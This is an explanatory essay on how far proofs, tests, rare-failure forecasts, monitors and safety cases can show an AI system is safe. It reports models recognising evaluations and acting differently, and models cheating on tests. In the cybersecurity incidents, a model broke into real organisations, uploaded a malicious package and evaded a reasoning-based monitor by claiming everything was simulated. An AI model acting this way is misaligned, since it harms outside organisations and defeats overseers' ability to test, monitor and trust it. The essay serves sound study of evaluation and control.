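If the customer paid a positive amount, the refund is never negative and never exceeds that amount, whatever number the model proposes. The proof allows for any input from the model, so it still holds if a customer tricks the model or the shop replaces it. The same approach can work for programs that decide which files an agent may read or which computers it may contact. Some evidence suggests that such barriers can withstand attack. Ammann reports that in an American defence research programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel resisted sustained attempts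 to break into real systems, including a helicopter.

These proofs depend on the barrier being the only way out. A verified program that controls an agent's network access is no help if someone plugs in a second cable that bypasses it. The proofs also don't cover what the model does within its limits, so the shop's model could still insult a customer or recommend a dangerous cleaning product.

The proof of the refund rule covers each refund separately, so a customer who complains twice about a £90 order could receive £90 each time. A programmer can fix this by recording what the shop has already paid back and proving a limit on the total, without knowing anything about the model's weights.

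## What tests of AI systems can establish

A proof can show that the refunds a shop's language model pays out stay within a limit, but it can't show that the model will be polite, because nobody has a formal specification of politeness. The shop has to test the model to find out how often it insults customers.

Suppose testers send the model 10,000 complaints, chosen at random from real customer complaints, and find no insults in its replies. The failure-free rule says that n clean trials support a claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which here is 0.03 percent. A shop that answers 50 complaints a day could expect no more than about one insult every two months. But if people used the same model a billion times, the same bound would allow 300,000 insults, and 10,000 trials can't show that the real number is zero, even if it is.

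The rule applies to a network with billions of weights as it does to the billing program, but its conditions are harder to meet. The tests have to resemble real use, the trials have to be independent, the test oracle has to detect every insult, and the model must not change after the test.

### Miles on the road

This problem came up with driverless cars before it did with chatbots. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, estimated that driverless cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and for some comparisons hundreds of billions, to demonstrate that they rarely kill or injure people.

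American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, so by the failure-free rule a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to support a claim that it is safer than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 14 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are a fifth safer than human drivers would take more than ten billion miles, because two such similar death rates are hard to tell apart. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

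Companies have collected much of the evidence on the safety of driverless cars by putting them into service. Waymo's driverless taxis passed 100 million miles in mid-2025, and the company has reported far fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers have in the same cities. That distance is long enough to provide useful evidence about injuries but not deaths, since human drivers would average only about one death over 100 million miles. Waymo also kept updating its software, so the results combine different versions of the system.

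### Predicting failures that testers have not seen

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question well on one try and badly on the next. If testers take one answer per question, a question that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries will usually look the same as one that never does.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this hidden difference. They estimate the probability that each test question produces the harmful behaviour, then look at how the worst probability grows as the number of questions increases. If Q(n) is roughly the probability for the worst question in n, they assume that for large n

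−log Q(n) = C / n<sup>k</sup>

and estimate C and k from the ten worst questions in the test. Suppose the worst question in 10 has a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup>, and the worst in 100 has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has halved, so it should halve again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is one in 100 for the worst question in 1,000, and one in ten for the worst in 10,000. A tester who asked the 100 questions once each would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

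Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts for the worst question were less accurate. Across all settings, including some with only 100 test questions, 72 percent were within a factor of ten, but some misses were so large that the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. The method also assumes that the test questions and the real ones come from the same distribution.

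Another approach makes the failure more common, then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the altered version gives it once in ten. Each harmful answer from the altered version then counts as a thousandth of one. In 500 tries, the altered version should give about 50 harmful answers, and 50/500 divided by 1,000 gives an estimate of one in 10,000 for the original. With 500 tries on the original, the tester would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful answer. The method requires the altered version to fail in the same ways as the original. If it never produces some kind of harmful answer that the original occasionally gives, the estimate leaves that kind out.

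The probability of a rare event can also be estimated in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, studied answers that run on far too long or repeat themselves. Their program finds the questions that produce the longest answers, searches similar questions for ones that produce even longer answers, and repeats the process. If one question in ten passes each stage, the probability of passing four stages is one in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 answers from a model. But the questions are strings of word fragments generated from random numbers, and the estimates varied substantially with how the strings were generated. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures can be used to compare models, but not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

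*PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of producing realistic examples of a model's rare behaviour. No earlier training method did better than the simple approach of sampling until the behaviour appears and then training a model on those examples. For the rarest behaviours, that sampling may take far too long.

### Models that can recognise a test

All these estimates are about the questions in the test. If a model can distinguish a test from real use, its behaviour in the test may not be representative of its behaviour in real use.

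Tests are often easy for an AI model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real conversations. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style wording. When it was not asked, the model only sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and in 0.018 percent of real conversations.

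More recent models much more often raise the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, so the 96 percent figure does not prove that the test results were wrong, but it does indicate how wrong they could be. Suppose the shop's model insults one customer in 100 when it treats a conversation as real, and nobody when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test conversations, 10,000 of them will contain about four insults. The testers would estimate a rate of 0.04 percent. The model would insult customers 25 times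 as often if it never suspected a test when talking to them, and running more tests would make the testers' estimate more precise without correcting this error.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use if the model can tell the two apart. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but the models could distinguish tests from real use. AISI has built a tool that makes its simulated workplaces more realistic, which should reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

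### When the surroundings were real

A model can also make the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The company found a fourth incident in August. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve hidden information from a target computer. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

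In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation, but concluded in a longer assessment in September that the model had discounted considerable evidence that its surroundings were real. When researchers restarted the run at various points with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

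Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. None of its cybersecurity exercises had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the setting was real or simulated. When researchers built one that did, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 percent. However, Anthropic had searched transcripts of about 141,000 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and the first three incidents involved only six of them, or about one in 23,500. These rates come from very different conditions, and nobody knows how often the more dangerous conditions arise in real use.

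The 31 and 33 percent figures are also hard to interpret. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have behaved better in a real system, or they might have made the same mistake as Mythos 5.

A more realistic test can be more dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Mythos 5 and says that in this case the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

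### A hundred questions, asked a hundred times

The 10,000 complaints in the shop's test were drawn separately. Suppose the testers had instead drawn 100 complaints and sent each one to the model 100 times. If the model always gave the same reply to a given complaint, the repetitions would add no information, and the bound would be 3/100, or 3 percent, which is a hundred times weaker.

Real models fall between these extremes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly, but their chance of getting all four variants in a family right, four times each, averaged 86 percent.

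If every answer had an independent 97 percent chance of being right, the chance of 16 right answers would be lower still, at 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or 61 percent. The models did better because their failures were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, had a 97.8 percent chance of answering a question correctly once and a 97.5 percent chance of answering it correctly four times in a row. It therefore got nearly every question either always right or always wrong, so the testers learned very little by asking again.

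Success on one question was also weak evidence of success on its variants. For the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them on only one of the four questions. Similarly, the billing program can be right at £99.99 and wrong at £100.

Different models often failed on the same variant. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same question and very little with the other three. A vote among several models would therefore catch fewer mistakes than if they failed independently, as Knight and Leveson found with programs that people wrote.

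Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the scores do not show how often models fail in everyday use. The scores also don't show that people are more reliable. Individual people working without tools correctly answered 91 percent of the questions that the researchers used to make the variants.

### Who marks the answers

Few organisations can have people read a million replies, so testers often use another AI model as the oracle. Its mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose one reply in 100,000 is an insult, and the oracle wrongly flags one polite reply in 1,000. A million replies would contain 10 insults and produce about 1,000 false alarms. People could check the flagged replies by hand, but any insults the oracle missed would be among the roughly 999,000 replies that nobody reads.

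Kelly and colleagues had another model check the answers their grader had marked wrong, and the second model judged about 3 percent of them possibly right. That is reassuring for a test of ability, but a safety test needs a check of the answers the grader has passed.

Adding questions to a test doesn't remove a grader's bias, such as a tendency to give one model's style of writing higher scores, because the bias affects the new questions too. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined four tests graded by AI models. On three, two graders with 30 questions gave more reliable comparisons than one grader could with any number of questions. On the fourth, one grader needed 153 questions to match two graders with 30.

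A model can also score well on a test by cheating. AISI developed a monitor to detect cheating in its own tests and checked it against examples that people had found by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases.

### What changes after the test

Testers often test a model under different conditions from those in which people use it, and changing even one setting can affect the results. For example, many models can put more or less effort into reasoning before they answer. On the exam by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5's consistency score was 68 percent at the highest effort and 35 percent at low effort, with the same weights.

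The conditions in which a model is used also change. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may have come from OpenAI's updates to the model's standing instructions, and some from changes in what people asked.

Sometimes two versions of a model differ by less than a test can measure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. After the incidents, the company concluded that leaving out the exercises had been a mistake and had probably contributed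 to the model's behaviour.

### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can make tests resemble real use by building them from records of it. Williams and colleagues took conversations between people and an existing model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company has begun using this method before releases.

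The new model's rate of misbehaviour in these replies is a forecast that the developer can check after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. For the kinds where it could be compared with OpenAI's older tests, which use questions chosen because earlier models failed on them, the method was right 92 percent of the time and the older tests 54 percent. GPT-5.2 also showed barely more signs of suspecting a test in these replies than in real conversations.

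The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, but they were more useful for the kinds of misbehaviour that did change. One forecast was far too low. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the test system and the real service, which are easier to correct for than a change in what people ask.

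Agents that edit files or send messages are harder to test this way, because an unreleased model could do damage if it acted on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using copies of the original code and records of earlier responses. When a third model was given a real transcript and a simulated one, it did no better than guessing at picking out the real one.

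Outside testers seldom have access to private conversations, but they can make rough forecasts from public ones. Forecasts based on a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data.

Tests are likely to miss very rare failures. If a disastrous reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of a million conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing it, yet a billion conversations would contain about 100 such replies. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. This helps only if testers can tell which conversations are risky.

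### Watching models in use

Monitoring a model after release avoids the difference between test and use, because the evidence comes from use itself. Besides measuring a failure rate, a monitor that works fast enough can stop an action before it does harm.

Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. New monitors, built to stop models that leave their test environments, caught them reliably. A more general filter in its coding tool would have stopped two. Another monitor reviews transcripts afterwards, including the model's reasoning. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model had stated that everything was simulated and the monitor therefore classified the actions as harmless. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

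A monitor is therefore another oracle, and its error rate has to be measured. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Monitors built after an incident are also likely to do well on that incident.

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that its stated reasons are not the real ones. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal activity because the model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. This method has been of limited help so far. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity during the incident and found only weak evidence that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state justified.

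### Safety cases

No single kind of evidence is enough, so some researchers want developers to combine several kinds in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This resembles the dependability case that Jackson recommends. In 2024 researchers from AISI and elsewhere published a template for a safety case about cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways people could do serious harm with a model, works out which abilities each would require, and chooses tasks that test for those abilities. If the model fails the tasks even when experts try hard to help it succeed, the developer concludes that the model does not add an unacceptable risk.

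Setting out the argument like this shows critics where to attack it. The list of harms may be incomplete, or the tasks may be harder than a real attack. The argument also fails once models are capable enough. After the incidents of 2026, nobody could argue that the strongest models are unable to break into real systems. Their developers must instead argue that the models will not do so or that safeguards will stop them, which is harder to establish with tests that a model may recognise as tests.

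Safety cases have critics in older industries too. Leveson has warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft's long record of successful flying meant it was safe.

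Outside assessors are less likely to share such assumptions, but they need access to the evidence. Anthropic has agreed to let the evaluator METR investigate its four incidents. The agreement includes access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information.
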